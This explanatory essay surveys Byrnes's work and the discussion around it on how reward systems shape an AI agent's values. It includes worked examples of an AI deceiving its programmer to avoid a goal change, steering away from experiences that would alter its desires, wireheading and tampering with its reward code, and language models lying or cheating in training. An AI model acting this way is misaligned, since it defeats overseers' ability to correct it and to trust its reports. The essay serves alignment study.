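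Another commenter thinks statisticians have largely solved the problem of flawed rewards, and that the agent should estimate how uncertain each reward is and subtract, say, five standard deviations from its expected value. A bold plan with an expected reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 would score −5, while a familiar plan with an expected reward of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would score 1.5. This could prevent a lot of reckless behavior and would encourage the agent to investigate before acting. But it wouldn't help much with false reports, because an AI that had often made them without being caught would be confident of the reward.

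### An agent that foresees a correction

An agent that can predict an override may treat it as one more obstacle. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer opening her laptop to change its goal. Suppose its critic gives curing cancer a value of 8 and gives whatever it would do after the change a value of 1. Letting her make the change is then worth 1. Tricking her, with an even chance of success, is worth

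0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5

Nothing has happened yet to trigger an override, so the innate circuit uses these values and the AI continues with the trick. If the critic also assigned a value of −10 to deceiving her, the trick would be worth −5.5 and the AI would accept the correction. Whether the override keeps working therefore depends on a learned dislike of deception, and Byrnes doubts that behaviorist rewards can teach it.

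An AI could also avoid a correction in a milder way, by staying out of situations that would change its desires. Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, and he does it himself: he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. An AI could also change its own learning rates, which is much easier than brain surgery would be for a person. Whether this is good or bad depends on whether the AI already has the values its designer wanted.

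Byrnes thinks most agents with long-term goals will resist changes to those goals. For example, someone partway through a years-long project to prevent nuclear war wouldn't take a drug that made them content to relax and accept the world as it is. But he doesn't think resistance is inevitable, because people often welcome the ways their desires change as they get older. A commenter replied that people may accept such changes only because they don't pursue their goals hard enough, so a much more capable AI might behave differently. They added that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had tried to design an agent with no incentive to protect its goals and found it unexpectedly hard.

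The same commenter doubts that a simple dislike of misleading people would be enough to stop an AI from doing so. A person whose fastest route to work goes through a smelly passage may dislike the smell but have no objection to wearing a mask that stops them from noticing it. An AI might similarly find a way to mislead people without triggering its dislike, or a way to remove the dislike. Byrnes agrees that "don't get caught misleading people" would be a dangerous motive. He also thinks that training could make getting caught unpleasant in itself, like stubbing a toe.

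Developers usually fix a misbehaving agent by turning it off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well until an AI can plan well enough to anticipate these corrections and prepare for them. Early in training, the AI would have poor values but be too incompetent to interfere. By the time it could interfere, it would need to want the corrections. If it didn't yet want them, good test results might only mean that it knew what the testers were looking for.

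### An agent that edits its own reward system

An AI's innate circuit could allow its own replacement, as in Byrnes's example of a person considering brain surgery. Suppose the AI considers changing its reward code to always output 100. If the Thought Assessors predict no damage or danger and the valence guess is +6, no fixed rule applies and the plan continues. A designer could add a Thought Assessor that detects tampering, but it too would have to learn from examples and could be wrong about a new idea.

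Byrnes describes a catch-22 about wireheading, in which an agent sets its own reward to the maximum. If the value function becomes perfectly accurate, it will give a wireheading plan a value of 100, and the AI will prefer that plan to an ordinary task worth 5. Otherwise, the agent still has the mismatch between value and reward that designers were trying to remove.

Trying tampering once could be enough to make the AI prefer it. Suppose the critic at first gives tampering a value of −2. If the AI tries it and gets an override of 100, a learning rate of 0.1 raises that value to 8.2, which is higher than the value of the ordinary task.

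Byrnes's solution is to judge each update by the designer's intention instead of its accuracy. If the critic learns how rewarding it would be to tamper, it becomes a better predictor but a worse guide to action, so the designer should prevent that update. The innate switch can't make this distinction by itself, because it trains the critic on whatever value the reward system outputs.

### Too much correction and too little

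Byrnes uses the word "sculpting" for the way rewards shape desires. An over-sculpted agent has learned its reward function so well that it exploits the function's flaws. For example, it might kidnap people's families to force them to rate it highly. An under-sculpted agent acts on values that rewards have not corrected enough. On this view, specification gaming comes from updates that make the agent's desires worse, and goal misgeneralization comes from missing updates.

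The simplest compromise would be to set the critic's learning rate to zero after a certain time while the AI continues to learn facts about the world. In ordinary machine learning, stopping early often helps because a system learns the main pattern first and the noise later. Byrnes doubts this would work for motives. "Don't mislead people" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require a model of what other people believe. He expects the AI to learn the second motive first, because people get annoyed as soon as they catch it misleading them.

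Stopping early also makes the result harder to predict. The AI's final values could depend on the order of its experiences, or even on the random numbers that started its training. As a commenter pointed out, there may be no safe point to stop, because an agent can exploit some flaws in its reward function while still misunderstanding other parts of it.

### Editing the critic directly

A designer could also write a value directly into the critic instead of training it with rewards. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Byrnes suggests finding a concept such as human flourishing inside the AI and giving it a very high valence. The designer would then turn off further changes to the AI's desires, or limit them so that this desire could never fade and no other could become as strong. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had made a similar proposal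 in 2022.

One worry is that the AI would make itself believe that people were flourishing. Byrnes answers that if a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, a person who loved the moon wouldn't want to be tricked into thinking that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to the ceiling. People judge a plan to deceive themselves by what they value now. A reader replied that people deceive themselves all the time, which is true, but they usually don't plan to.

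It would also be hard to find the right concept. The activity that a designer labels "human flourishing" might represent a person saying those words in a video. Even if the designer found the right concept, Byrnes now thinks the plan would be unreliable, because a concept is a loose bundle of associations that changes as the AI learns. When people wonder whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own feelings about it. An AI without human-like social instincts would have only the associations, and might extend them in ways that people would find absurd. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023, though he admits that his expectation of blatant failures is more a hunch than a worked-out argument.

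### Learning only at the right moments

Byrnes prefers to look for rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking. His main example from humans is compassion. He imagines a supernatural being that offers him a bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse because merely thinking about the aliens' suffering would feel bad.

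To explain this, he proposes that the brain has a learned detector for other people and trains it only when they are physically present, for instance when innate circuits recognize a face or a voice. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to thoughts. A person can therefore feel bad about harming someone far away, and doesn't unlearn the feeling just because cheating absent friends is sometimes rewarding.

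This changes the arbitration rule, because the innate circuit now also controls when experience can change a prediction. The change resembles the pauses in learning that Byrnes added to his valence circuit in 2026. But the change wouldn't solve the whole problem. Curiosity is also a reward that depends on thoughts, and Byrnes thinks it makes an AI more dangerous. A commenter pointed out that an AI might learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity the reward system checks for, and Byrnes partly agreed.

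Another commenter thought that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and that most people behave well largely because they depend on others and fear getting caught. Byrnes accepted this. He uses human kindness only to show that such motives are possible, and doesn't claim that everyone has them. In a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he discusses three ways that copying these motives into an AI could fail. The AI might care about the wrong set of beings, its honesty might depend on a balance of power that no longer exists, or its long-term goals might gradually crowd out its virtues.

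Some other proposals, by contrast, need an agent that really does optimize its reward. A comment on *Reward Function Design* (2025) describes one such method, which mathematically modifies an AI's goal so that the AI is useful but still allows people to shut it down. A critic that stopped learning early would undermine this method, so designers need to know what the reward is supposed to do before they decide how much to sculpt an agent's desires.

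### Values that come from culture

Some people expect learned values to be more reliable than Byrnes does. One commenter argued that people get much of their morality from culture and reasoning, and gradually come to feel it. The commenter reasoned that innate compassion can't be enough, because hardly anyone objected to slavery before the 18th century, even people who saw slaves suffering every day. This commenter would rather have the world ruled by something with the morality of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, than by a randomly chosen human.

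Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, especially from people they admire. Moral movements also draw on feelings that people already have, which is why nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. Both views could be right about humans. If innate drives make people receptive to moral ideas and culture supplies the ideas, an AI might need something like both.

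Another commenter suggested treating the reward function as a starting point and then teaching an AI over time, as parents raise a child. Byrnes agrees that the training environment matters but thinks no environment could make up for a bad enough reward function. He cites identical twins, whose personalities are about equally similar whether they grow up together or in different families in the same country. But twins also share a human reward system, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much teaching could do for an AI with a different one.

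### Language models and continual learning

Most of this argument concerns an agent whose reward system runs while it acts. A language model in ordinary use has no reward or critic running, so its reward system can't override a bad plan. The model also can't raise its reward by tampering with the reward system, though training may have left it with a tendency to try. Designers have to correct it by retraining it or adding controls around it.

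Goal misgeneralization and reward hacking can still happen during training, and their effects can persist in the finished model. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that future AIs trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive people for higher reward and acquire goals that conflict with human interests. Their argument doesn't depend on the AIs having a brain-like switch.

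Byrnes thinks language models are safer than his imagined AGI because most of their abilities come from imitating human text. In his view, training on human ratings adds little ability and changes the model only slightly. Too much of it tends to make the model produce harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over. But he noted in 2025 that models trained on automatically checked tasks had often lied and cheated, and that more of this training could dilute the good influence of human text. If so, imitation is less reassuring when more of a model's abilities come from reinforcement learning.

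*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training should favor reasoning about reward over habits that happen to earn it. It predicts that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely, and that with enough variety such reasoning can dominate even if it is very rare at first. This is plausible because reasoning about what will earn reward helps in every task, while a habit learned for one task may be useless in the next. But the model is simplified, and real training might favor a general wish to do what people ask, since that would also help across tasks.

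Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motives that resemble reward-seeking. It warns against looking only for AIs that want reward itself, because similar motives may be just as plausible and carry different risks. Once a model is trained, which of these motives it has matters more than whether a reward signal is still running, because a model that learned to work out what its graders want can keep doing so after grading ends.

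Continual learning would make language models more like the agents Byrnes describes. A model that kept learning from rewards while in use could correct a mistaken value after release, as the cleaning robot eventually did. It could also learn from its users that flattery or undetected cheating leads to reward. Unlike a model that has stopped learning, it would have a reason to influence its own updates.

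An AI that keeps learning after release would also be harder to inspect. In *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, Byrnes asks whether developers would have to keep pausing such an AI to examine its changing beliefs and desires, and whether a less careful competitor would then overtake them. A developer can test a fixed model once and release the same model to everybody, but tests of a continually learning AI would cover only the values it had on the day of testing. The real world would become part of its training environment, and its designers would control very little of what it learned there.
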